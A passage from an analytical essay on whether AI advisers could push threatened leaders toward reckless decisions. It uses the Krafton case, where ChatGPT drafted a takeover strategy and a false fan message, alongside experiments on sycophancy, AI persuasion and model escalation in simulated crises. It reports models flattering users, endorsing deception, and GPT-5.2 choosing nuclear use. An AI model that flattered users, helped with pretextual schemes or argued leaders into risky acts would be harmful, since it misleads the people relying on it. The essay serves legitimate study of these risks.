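Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. On 10 June it sent the founders a legal letter demanding that they return to leading the game's development. Two days later it posted a message to fans on the studio's websites without the studio's involvement. The message, which Kim had suggested that ChatGPT draft, falsely claimed that Cleveland and McGuire were considering an invitation to take charge of the sequel.

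Krafton also took control of the studio's account on Steam, the online store where millions of players had registered interest in the game. The studio could not in practice launch the game without the account, so Gill had to negotiate. When the talks stalled, Yoon told Kim on 27 June that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date."

On 1 July, 29 days after Park's warning, Krafton sent dismissal letters to all three. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

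### The ruling and the settlement

After the sellers sued, Krafton stopped relying on that reason. It argued instead that the founders, with Gill's help, had hidden that they had withdrawn from making games, and that all three had improperly downloaded company data.

Will rejected both arguments in her opinion of 16 March 2026. Krafton had known since February 2024 that Cleveland would not work directly on the sequel, and its finance staff had processed the founders' pay cuts. She held that the downloads were wrong, but that the three had made them to protect the studio's work during a takeover attempt. They also returned the company's files. To dismiss them on these grounds, Krafton had to prove intentional dishonesty, which she interpreted as a conscious aim to deceive. She concluded that Krafton had wanted to avoid the payment and had looked for a pretext.

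The judge ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with control over the studio, including the game's release. She did not reinstate the founders, because the contract required only one of the three to stay and Gill had been doing the operational work. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time between Gill's dismissal and her ruling, to 15 September 2026. The sellers kept their option to extend it by another six months. She left damages for a second phase.

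According to D'Angelo's *Krafton Agrees to Pay Bonuses to Entire Staff of Subnautica 2 Dev*, the studio released the game in early access on 14 May 2026 and it sold more than four million copies. Engadget's *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* reports that those sales were enough to trigger the bonus. By 1 July the two sides had settled and agreed to dismiss all proceedings, so the second phase will not produce a ruling.

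Gill, the studio's chief executive, stepped down under the settlement, but Kim did not. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to everyone at the studio in three annual instalments. Gill told Bloomberg that the development team would receive significantly more than under the original agreement. Krafton ended up facing the lawsuit Park had warned about and still had to pay bonuses. ChatGPT's first answer, that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, was right.

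### Krafton's account

Krafton denied scheming to avoid the earnout. It told PC Gamer that its work that June was an attempt to repair relations with the founders, get them back to their jobs and release a successful game. It also claimed to have offered a longer earnout period if they returned to the roles the contract required. But Will found that Park had only told them she was willing to help secure an adjustment and had declined to discuss details.

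Some of Krafton's complaint was accurate. Cleveland testified that he worked about four hours a week, on a film of *Subnautica*. McGuire had moved to projects on the social effects of games, and Gill had encouraged him to stay in a reduced role when he wanted to quit. Will agreed that both founders had given up the game-making duties they held at the time of the sale, but not that they had concealed this or that the contract required them to keep those duties. A buyer who had paid $500 million partly for two celebrated designers could still feel cheated. Because Kim's grievance had some basis, any adviser would have found it easier to build on.

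The eventual sales fit Krafton's claim that the game needed more time. It sold four million copies in about seven weeks, compared with a forecast of 1.67 million for a longer period in 2025. But the forecast may have been too low, and the lawsuit gave the game a lot of publicity. Krafton's own publishing team had also supported the August release.

Kim's explanation that he treated ChatGPT as a search engine is plausible for many of the dozens of questions he said he asked it each day about Krafton's business. It doesn't fit the no-deal strategy well, because that was a plan of action written for his situation. Some colleagues may have thought he relied on ChatGPT too much. GamesRadar+'s *Krafton CEO confirms he "actually searched on ChatGPT"* reports that a lawyer questioning Yoon quoted Krafton executives as saying that Kim should return to Korea and "start working with humans".

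### How much ChatGPT changed

Several of Krafton's actions had a human source at least as early as the no-deal strategy. Will gives no exact date for the strategy, but her account places it around 5 June.

| What Krafton did | Earliest human source on record | ChatGPT's known part |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to delay the release | Kim, who questioned the timing on 20 May | None at that stage |
| Set up Project X | None | Suggested a task force |
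| Appealed to fans | Yoon, who circulated a draft announcement on 4 June | Recommended early public messaging |
| Sent a legal letter | The legal department, which circulated a draft on 6 June | Recommended preparing legal materials |
| Took over the Steam account | None | Recommended securing control of publishing |
| Dismissed the three leaders | Kim, who was considering it by 2 June | None in the published excerpts |

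ChatGPT seems to have had the most influence on the task force and the Steam account. But an experienced strategy department could have thought of both, and the fact that the court opinion names no earlier human source doesn't prove that nobody had suggested them. The published evidence points to Kim and Yoon as the source of the dismissals, which did the most to lose Krafton the case.

Kim had chosen his aim before ChatGPT's first recorded answer, and that answer discouraged him. The chatbot was complying with an aggrieved leader, and nothing suggests that it had aims of its own or stood to gain from a takeover. The decision concerned a video game, not access to an AI system or its release, and there is no sign that ChatGPT presented the takeover as the only way for Krafton to survive.

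ChatGPT gave Kim a structure for his plans. On 1 June he had a grievance and wanted to punish the people he blamed, and within days he had a list of tasks under headings that he could forward to Yoon. Yoon agreed at trial that Kim had sent him the chatbot's recommendations, so ChatGPT's text reached at least one of the people who carried out the campaign.

ChatGPT was also fast, which Kim gave as his reason for using it. Park's warning, ChatGPT's discouraging first answer, the task force and Yoon's list of next steps all came within about three days. Outside lawyers would probably have taken longer and asked to read the contract first, and the delay might have given Kim time to cool down.

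Finally, ChatGPT kept helping after people had objected, but so did the human advisers. Park could advise against a dismissal and could, in principle, have refused to work on the next plan, whereas Kim did not have to win over ChatGPT, which had no career or reputation to protect. Yet Park took part in the June talks and stayed on the studio's board. Krafton filled that board with its own representatives, and it then voted to block the release. The lawyers wrote their letter, and Yoon proposed the takeover. Krafton's staff might have carried out much the same campaign without a chatbot.

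In their early warnings, Park told Kim that "a simple dismissal alone" would achieve little, and ChatGPT told him that the earnout would be hard to cancel, but neither is on record as telling him to honour the contract. Kim could accept both answers and still ask for a more elaborate plan. He moved from asking whether Krafton could escape the payment to asking how it could pressure the people it would owe. A chatbot that treats each question separately can give a sound warning and then help with a plan that the warning should have ruled out. ChatGPT may also have been telling Kim what he wanted to hear, a chatbot habit that the experiments in the next section measure with other users.

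A misaligned adviser in ChatGPT's place would have had much less persuading to do, because Kim supplied the grievance, the argument from duty and the deadline himself. He carried out ChatGPT's plan with more than $190 million at stake. Persuading a leader to adopt an aim he does not already have would be harder, and the Krafton case provides no evidence that a chatbot could do it.

### What the deleted chats might have shown

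Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs. PC Gamer reports that they included the conversation about cancelling the earnout and the one about the no-deal strategy, while other chats from the same period survived. Kim said he deleted the chats that contained confidential company information after learning that OpenAI could use it for training. That is a reasonable worry for a chief executive, but it led him to delete the two conversations that mattered most to the case.

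Krafton had flatly denied the sellers' allegation about ChatGPT one day before the transcripts of Kim's testimony came out. It also accused Cleveland of reminding McGuire and Gill to delete anything "incriminating" from their own ChatGPT accounts.

The most important evidence survived because Kim had copied it into messages to colleagues. Will quotes the strategy that Kim forwarded and his comments on ChatGPT's answers, but none of his prompts. Baker Botts' *A Video Game Lawsuit Shows How Discovery into AI Chat Logs is Changing the Game* nevertheless describes both his prompts and the chatbot's replies as especially persuasive to the court. Will also based her finding of pretext on Park's warning, the earnout forecasts and Krafton's changing reasons for the dismissals.

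The prompts would show who introduced each idea. ChatGPT would bear much more responsibility if Kim asked how to settle the dispute and it suggested a takeover than if he asked for a way to take over the studio and it filled in the details. His message of 2 June is consistent with either. "Now" and "starts to answer" could mean that ChatGPT had been more encouraging earlier, or only that he had reached the point of asking about cancellation. Kim testified through a translator, so if he wrote the message in Korean, the English tense may mean little.

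The full logs could also show whether Kim gave ChatGPT the clause that left the three in control, whether the no-deal strategy included a warning about breaking the contract, and whether he kept asking the same question until he got an answer he liked.

Dhanawade and colleagues advise companies to apply a proper retention policy to AI chats and warn that deleting them may make matters worse in court. An AI developer would have another reason to keep them if it ever had to find out whether one of its models had steered a decision. Excerpts that a leader forwards are poor evidence because the leader chooses which answers to pass on and usually leaves out the questions. Investigators would need the whole conversation, including the answers the leader ignored.

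## Experiments on how chatbot advice changes people's judgement

The Krafton case can't show how much ChatGPT changed Kim's decisions in the dispute, because we can't know what he would have decided without it. Experiments can measure such effects because researchers choose at random who gets which advice. One recent experiment tested whether executives forecast better after consulting a chatbot or after talking to each other. Other researchers studied how people in a personal quarrel change when a chatbot takes their side. A third team tested whether AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and professional fundraisers.

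None of these experiments put the participants or their companies under threat. The results therefore show an AI adviser's influence in ordinary conditions, but not whether fear would increase it.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

In the Harvard Business Review article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) report an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Each participant looked at a recent chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's share price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the forecast in small groups without AI and the others to consult ChatGPT. Those using ChatGPT were told not to talk to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

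The two groups started with similar expectations. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the ChatGPT users then raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while the discussion groups lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts were less accurate than their first, and the discussion groups' were significantly more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence, while the discussion groups became less likely to.

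One group consulted only ChatGPT and the other only colleagues, so part of the gap between them may come from the benefits of discussion rather than from any harm done by ChatGPT. A third group that reconsidered its forecasts without either would have helped to separate the two effects. The drop in accuracy among the ChatGPT users is stronger evidence of harm, but it depends on how Nvidia's share price moved, since a rally would have favoured the group that had raised its forecasts. ChatGPT also had no live market data, so a newer system might do better.

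Decimals are also a weak measure of confidence, because someone who has just read a chatbot's figures may copy its style without feeling any surer.

Parra-Moyano and his co-authors offer five explanations:

- ChatGPT extended Nvidia's past rise into the future.
- Its detailed, confident answers impressed the executives.
- It had none of the unease that a person might feel on seeing a price climb so fast.
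- People in the discussion groups moderated their views so as not to look naive.
- Access to a sophisticated tool made its users feel that they knew everything.

An experiment with two groups can't distinguish between these explanations, but separate evidence supports the first. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) found that language models' forecasts extend recent trends in share prices, although returns on individual stocks tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their stated ranges were too narrow. People make a similar mistake about trends, so a chatbot may repeat an executive's own error in more detail.

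The ChatGPT users became more hopeful about somebody else's company, whereas a survival argument depends on a leader becoming more fearful about their own. The same habit could still support such an argument, because a chatbot that extends a rival's recent progress in a straight line would raise the leader's estimate of p, the chance of losing the company by waiting. This is a guess about the error's effect, since no participant in the Nvidia experiment faced such a question.

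The benefit of discussion may be the more useful result for a company in trouble. If threat-rigidity leaves a frightened leader with fewer people to consult, he or she is more likely to end up like the ChatGPT users, who had a fluent adviser but nobody to argue with.

### When a chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel

The closest experimental evidence on grievance comes from research on sycophancy in personal disputes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how often 11 AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, approved of what a user had done. They gave the models 3,027 general requests for advice and compared the answers with those of Reddit users and newspaper-style advice columnists. The humans approved 39% of the time. The models' rate was on average 47% higher, apparently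 in percentage points, which would put it at about 86%.

The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The community had decided that the writer of every post was in the wrong, but the models cleared the writer in 51% of the posts. When users described harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models approved 47% of the time.

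For the general questions and the harmful acts, these rates cover only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 general questions, so the 86% applies to less than a third of them. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted the remaining answers in other ways.

Their human baseline, the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the conflict, is also open to question. After a critical letter from a researcher named Meng, they conceded in *Science* in July 2026 that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as adviser, editor and assistant. They defended theirs as reflecting one common expectation of an adviser, and it seems the right standard for a chief executive in a dispute. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes the exchange.

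Approval can be hard to recognise as flattery. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and suggested it came from a real wish to understand the relationship.

#### What happened to the people who got the flattery

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dispute described on Reddit, where most users had blamed the person who posted it. They then read an AI response that either defended or criticised them. In the second, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable,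 and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

| Measure, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants thought they were in the right | 2.04 higher with the flattering AI | 1.04 higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 1.45 lower | 0.49 lower |

Participants with a real conflict also trusted the flattering chatbot 8 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They were about equally likely to describe each version as objective.

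The biggest weakness is the lack of a neutral chatbot for comparison. One chatbot defended people and the other condemned them, so the difference of 1.04 could come from flattery making people surer, criticism making them doubt themselves, or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a later set of studies, includes a neutral AI that presents several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. But the result in its title is about how people experience talking to other humans, not how sure they are in a dispute.

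The conflicts also differ from a business grievance. They concerned matters such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable, in which the participant might be at fault, whereas Kim believed that others had wronged him. A chatbot that agrees with someone who feels wronged could have a stronger effect, because that person is already angry, or a weaker one, because they are already sure they are right.

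Even so, the flattering chatbot mentioned the other person less often and gave less attention to that person's point of view, a detail that fits the worry about grievance well. In the illustration of a leader's choice between acting and waiting, this resembles a fall in w, the weight the leader gives to harm to others.

*Science* published an extended version in March 2026. It had three experiments and 2,405 participants, according to The Decoder, and reached much the same results, with models approving of users' actions 49% more often than people did. Neither using a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling participants that the response came from an AI made a difference. Fortune reports that the people who had discussed a real conflict then wrote a letter to the other person involved. The letters bring the study a little closer to behaviour, but it still mainly measured what people said they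 intended to do.

#### Whether people can resist flattery they notice

Knowing that a chatbot flatters may not protect a leader from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings about flattery in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the same flattering chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat, and the strongest version warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong and that this had harmed other people's relationships. The two versions that mentioned flattery slightly lowered trust in the chatbot but had no reliable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to make amends.

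Everyone in that experiment got the flattering chatbot, so it doesn't replicate the original finding. It also doesn't rule out a small benefit from warnings. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect worth detecting, and the data for the stronger warnings are compatible with a reduction of about 0.2 in how right people felt.

Heavy flattery seems easier to spot. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants judged chatbot responses to personal and work conflicts that ranged from critical to extremely flattering. They noticed the increase, and in most cases they found the most flattering responses less warm. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that agreement doesn't always increase trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the chatbot expresses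 agreement. An executive would probably see through crude praise, but flattery is harder to notice in a measured paragraph that treats the executive's view as the sensible starting point.

Models may also agree more with users who seem more committed to their position. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found this using single, artificial prompts on questions without a clear right answer, so real conversations may differ. It advises asking a question instead of stating a belief. If Kim wrote to ChatGPT as he wrote to his colleagues, he was giving it a strong cue to agree.

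Most of these experiments lasted minutes. Dana Calacci, a Pennsylvania State University researcher quoted in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, has found that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer people use a model.

### AI against debate champions and fundraisers

A misaligned adviser might need to change a user's view, not just strengthen it as a flattering chatbot does. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how well AI systems change people's views, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

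In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. They did not learn whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a chat unrelated to politics.

The 56 human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

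| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

None of the 275 individual humans in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it was held to human length and speed. With these limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 37 without them.

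Across the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. The researchers did not vary the number of claims directly, so they can't say whether each claim makes a case more persuasive or whether a long list simply makes it look strong.

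In the final experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a chat with an AI, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was a little more than three times as large, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.5 and 11.6 pence.

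The effects had faded by September 2026, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. People who had talked with an AI about Save the Children no longer gave more than those who had talked with a canvasser.

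In all of these experiments, the AI systems argued for a position because the researchers told them to. The results show what current models can do when given that task, but not whether a model would try to persuade its users for reasons of its own.

### Whether a chief executive would be harder to persuade

Most participants in the quarrel and persuasion studies were paid a modest fee to take online surveys. A chief executive usually knows more about the decision, has more to lose, can consult expert staff and can take a few days to decide. These differences should make persuasion harder, and the studies give some idea of how much harder.

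Knowledge of the issue reduced the AI's advantage only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, its lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. These were members of the public discussing policy, and a chief executive knows his or her own company much better than that. But a race argument depends most on how close a competitor is, and the leader may have little more evidence about that than the adviser does. The Nvidia experiment is the only one of the three that used real managers, and their experience did not stop them from making worse forecasts.

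The effects of chatbot advice may differ when the stakes are higher. When Cheng and colleagues moved from imagined disputes to real ones, the effect on how right people felt fell by half, and the effect on making amends fell by two thirds. The experiments also differed in other ways, since people read one response in the first and held a conversation in the second. Still, the drop fits the common expectation that people are harder to persuade about something they have lived through. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller decision than releasing an AI model, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that persuasion may work differently when more is at stake.

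Expert staff could be the best protection. They can check claims that a leader has no time to check, which matters if a long list of claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true. They also compete with the AI to persuade the leader. The human persuaders in the experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A finance director with ten years in the job, speaking in person, might well be more persuasive than a chatbot that outperforms a debate champion by text. But access to good advice is not enough, since Maria Park's correct warning at Krafton did not stop Kim.

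Having time to check advice similarly limits an AI's influence. A leader who reads a two-page memo and discusses it the next day is in roughly the position of someone facing the slowed-down AI, which was no more persuasive than a well-prepared human, while a leader who chats with the AI late at night faces it at full speed. Companies could cheaply require that AI advice on major decisions arrive as a short document that somebody else has checked. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this limit in debates, not with company memos, so the idea needs its own test.

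Leaders are also more exposed than the participants in the persuasion experiments, who had one short conversation on a topic, or at most a few. A leader may consult the same system every day, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off. It matters less that an effect fades if the leader signs an approval the same afternoon as the conversation.

On balance, a single conversation would probably move a chief executive less than it moved these participants. How much that matters depends on how close the leader already is to approving the plan. In the earlier illustration, the leader acts once the estimated chance of losing the company by waiting passes 60%. If an AI could move that estimate by five points, a leader at 20% would still wait and a leader at 58% would act. (Points of agreement with a policy are not points of probability, so the experiments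 can't supply the real figure.)

### What an experiment on threat would need

A test of the whole idea would have to vary both the threat and the advice. Researchers could give experienced managers the same risky plan for a fictional company, and tell half of them that a rival was about to overtake the company. Within each half, some managers would get an argument for the plan from an AI, some would get the same argument from a human adviser, and some would get no advice.

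The experiment would test whether the AI's case persuades threatened managers more than secure ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises approval of the plan from 20% to 30% among managers who feel secure, and from 30% to 55% among those who feel threatened. The threat would have added 15 points to the AI's effect. If approval instead rose by 10 points in both groups, threat and advice would each have raised approval, but fear would not have made managers easier to persuade. Comparing the AI with the human adviser would show whether any of these effects were particular to AI.

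The researchers would also have to vary the wording of the threat, because March and Shapira's model predicts that people react differently to missed targets than to possible bankruptcy.

Such an experiment would be expensive. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting a single effect of the same size, and even hundreds of senior executives are hard to recruit. It is also unclear which way using a fictional company would bias the result. Managers would fear less for a fictional company than for their own, but Cheng and colleagues' participants were easier to sway about an imagined quarrel than about a real one.

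## Experiments on what models recommend when survival is at stake

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI which position to argue for, but a leader who asks an open question leaves that choice to the model. Even a model with no hidden aim might give bolder advice because the leader says that the company, or the leader's job, is in danger.

A model could write the same reckless memo for two different reasons. It might accept the leader's framing, as when a chief executive writes that the company will be dead in six months unless it ships now, and the model reasons from that claim as if it were fact. Or the model might itself present the situation as a matter of survival, because a frightened leader is more likely to approve something that serves the model's own ends. *AI 2027* describes a hypothetical example of the second.

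A firm in real danger may have good reason to take more risk, so bolder advice isn't always a fault. If the facts stay the same but the advice changes with the wording or the model's assigned role, the model is more likely to have absorbed the framing.

### Whether a model keeps backing a failing division

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested o4-mini, a language model that OpenAI released in April 2025, for escalation of commitment. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. The basic set-up comes from a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, who later helped propose the threat-rigidity thesis. In that experiment, people put the most money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

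#### The model as investor

In the first study, o4-mini played a financial executive who put $10 million of research money into one of two divisions. The model was told that senior managers were watching and that the executive's job depended on sound judgement. Five years later in the scenario, it had to split another $20 million between the divisions. In a comparison condition, it played a new executive whose predecessor had made the first investment.

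When the first division had done badly, the model gave it an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the original choice and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. When the division had done well, it got about $14 million in both conditions. The model moved money away from the failing division, and it moved slightly more when it was responsible for the original choice and its job was at stake, which is the opposite of what people did.

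#### The model as adviser

Of the four studies, the second is the closest to a leader consulting an AI. In its prompts, a vice-president who had put $10 million into one division without the model's help asked for its opinion on a plan to invest another $20 million. In half of the 2,000 trials, the vice-president wanted to reinvest in the same division, which Barkett and colleagues call escalation. In the other half, the vice-president wanted to switch to the other division, which they call rational. When the first division had done badly, the prompt added that senior managers were watching the decision closely.

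The support rate appears to be the share of trials in which the model backed whatever the vice-president proposed. In some conditions, a high rate therefore means support for staying, and in others for leaving.

| Results of the first division | Vice-president's plan | Support for the plan (500 trials each) |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
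| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |

Barkett and colleagues combine these conditions and report that the model supported escalation in 520 trials (26%). That total is misleading, because in 492 of them the model backed a plan to switch. It backed reinvestment in only 28 of the 1,000 trials in which the vice-president proposed it, always after good results. It never backed reinvestment when the division was failing, including when managers were watching.

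The other rates are puzzling. As an investor, o4-mini gave most of the money to a division that had done well, but as an adviser it usually supported moving money out of such a division. After bad results, it mostly rejected both plans. It might have recommended splitting the money instead, but the support rates don't show this. The zero rate is reassuring, though a model that rejects nearly every plan from a nervous executive may just be cautious.

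#### Two models deciding together

In the third study, two copies of the model discussed a failing investment for three rounds before deciding. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one was the vice-president and the other only an adviser, and in 99.2% when they were equals. If that is right, a leader who asks a second AI to check the first could end up more committed to a bad plan.

However, the published figures contain an error. The results table again lists 46.2% and 99.2% as the two groups' average shares of money given to the consumer division, but it puts the overall average at 48.7%, which is impossible because the groups are almost equal in size. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

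#### The model under personal pressure

In their fourth study, Barkett and colleagues combined many pressures. The model played a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. That division was declining while another gained ground. The character's job and reputation were at risk, and their stock options depended on the declining division. The character also faced a divorce and a child's college tuition. The model had $50 million to divide.

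The model gave the failing division an average of 69%, and at least 60% in nearly all of the 2,000 trials. In the first study, when it played an executive with only a job at risk, it had given a failing division about 23%.

The difference is large, but its cause is unclear. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version of the fourth study without the pressures, so they could only compare the result with an even split. The 20 years of loyalty might have produced the same result without the divorce. The stock options also gave the character a selfish reason to favour the division, so the model may have been playing the character well.

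That would still matter to a company. Executives ask chatbots to write memos in their voice, though they don't usually tell a chatbot to pretend to be them. A model that writes as a cornered executive might take on that executive's judgement as well as the style. In this study, though, o4-mini made the decision itself, and nobody has shown that it would recommend the same choice to a vice-president who described the same troubles.

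Results on the simpler sunk-cost bias are mixed. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 work by Malberg and colleagues in which models recommended continuing failing projects once a prompt mentioned past spending. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no such effect under any condition it tried. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the effect was zero in nine of 12 conditions and below two percentage points in the others. Those conditions included more and less agreeable personas, a much milder change than giving a character a failing career and a divorce.

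### Poker players with fewer chips

Escalation of commitment means sticking with a losing choice. A leader under threat may instead want to try something new and dangerous, and poker is a better test of that. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi. They recorded how often each model chose to enter a hand before the shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

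To begin with, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered between 18% and 23%. Rong and colleagues then increased the pressure in two ways.

First, the researchers increased the larger of the two forced bets from 10 chips to 50, 100 and then 200, while every player still started with 1,000. At the highest level, a player's starting chips covered only five of these bets. Most models entered fewer hands and raised less often as the bet grew. Claude changed the most, with the share of hands it entered falling by about 4.75 percentage points at each step. GPT-5.4 mainly cut back on raising, and Gemini hardly changed.

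Second, they cut one player's chips to 500 or 100 and left everyone else's alone, which is more like a single company in trouble. Most models again became more cautious, and there was no general "last-stand" response.

As in Laughhunn and colleagues' study of managers, the gamble could ruin the player, while folding cost at most a forced bet. The results may therefore not carry over to survival arguments, which present doing nothing as the fatal choice. The prompt also described the game as a closed research task with no real money, and nobody told the models that an employer was about to fail.

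### Models acting as chief executive

In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic business setting. They gave five models conflicting advice from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing at invented companies, then asked them to move money between the companies' business units. The models were small or fairly old, and included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-OSS-20B. Each model faced each of the 13 scenarios once.

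The companies that were short of cash also differed from the rest in many other ways. Dai and colleagues never presented the same company with and without a cash shortage, so their scores can't show how financial pressure affects a model's decisions.

The most common fault was moving too little money for the company's situation, which the model did in 21 of the 65 runs. Dai and colleagues did not list excessive aggression as the main fault in any run. Their scoring partly explains this, because it penalised small moves at companies that needed a transformation more heavily than large moves at companies that needed stability. Still, the results don't suggest that models generally become reckless when put in charge of a weak company.

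One case is a useful exception. A company had heavy debts and enough cash for 8.2 months, and one of its units was in a fast-growing market. The finance chief warned that a large shift of money could lead lenders to review their terms. The technology chief said the unit could not absorb a shift of more than six percentage points without new infrastructure. The marketing chief wanted to move 20 to 25% of the company's resources because the opportunity was about to close.

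Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21%, arguing that the growth window had to take priority. Two other models moved 12% and 14% and postponed or limited the rest, while the remaining two moved 6% and 7%. Claude seems to have adopted the framing of the marketing chief, who said that time was running out, even though the same prompt included warnings from finance and technology. Each model was run only once, so Claude's answer could also be chance, and the experiment doesn't show whether the deadline or the marketing chief's other arguments mattered.

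### Deadlines and defeat in simulated nuclear crises

War games provide stronger evidence that a deadline can make a model bolder. Kenneth Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models made the decisions themselves rather than advising a firm. Nine of the 21 games had no explicit deadline. In the other 12, the side that was behind when time ran out would lose.

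Payne scored each move on an escalation scale, but the models saw only verbal descriptions, not the numbers. A score of 125 meant nuclear threats and displays, 450 meant the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 meant a threat of strategic strikes, and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in all of them. Claude's median peak was about 850 either way, so a deadline had little room to raise it.

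In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn of a contest over resources. It acknowledged that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but reasoned that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then chose limited nuclear use and won. This is a survival argument, and its premise was true within the game because the model had no later turn to recover in.

That may be why these results differ from the poker results. A poker player with few chips can fold and wait for better cards, but a leader who is losing at the deadline gains nothing by waiting. The comparison is loose because the games and models were different, but it fits the earlier account of gambling for resurrection.

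Payne tied deadlines to particular scenarios rather than adding them to otherwise identical crises. Some of these scenarios also involved the collapse of a regime or fear of a first strike, which may explain part of the change. He considers this unlikely because each model behaved fairly consistently across scenarios, but 21 games are too few to settle it. The simulation also randomly made some moves more extreme. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, after it had chosen moves scored at 950 and 725.

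The rules also rewarded boldness. Players won mainly by gaining territory, and the harm that GPT-5.2's weapons would have done to civilians did not count against it in the final result. It still tried to strike only military targets. No model in any of the games chose a concession, even when it was losing. An AI advising a company would face different incentives, but it could also overlook concessions.

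### Changing the instructions but not the facts

Most of these experiments changed the situation, by taking away chips or adding a deadline. Changing only what the model is told about its employer's priorities is a more informative test of absorbed framing. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) did this with eight models in 3,600 trials. Some received a standing instruction to maximise profitability, like one a company might give its in-house assistant. The models then judged ambiguous signs of safety and compliance problems.

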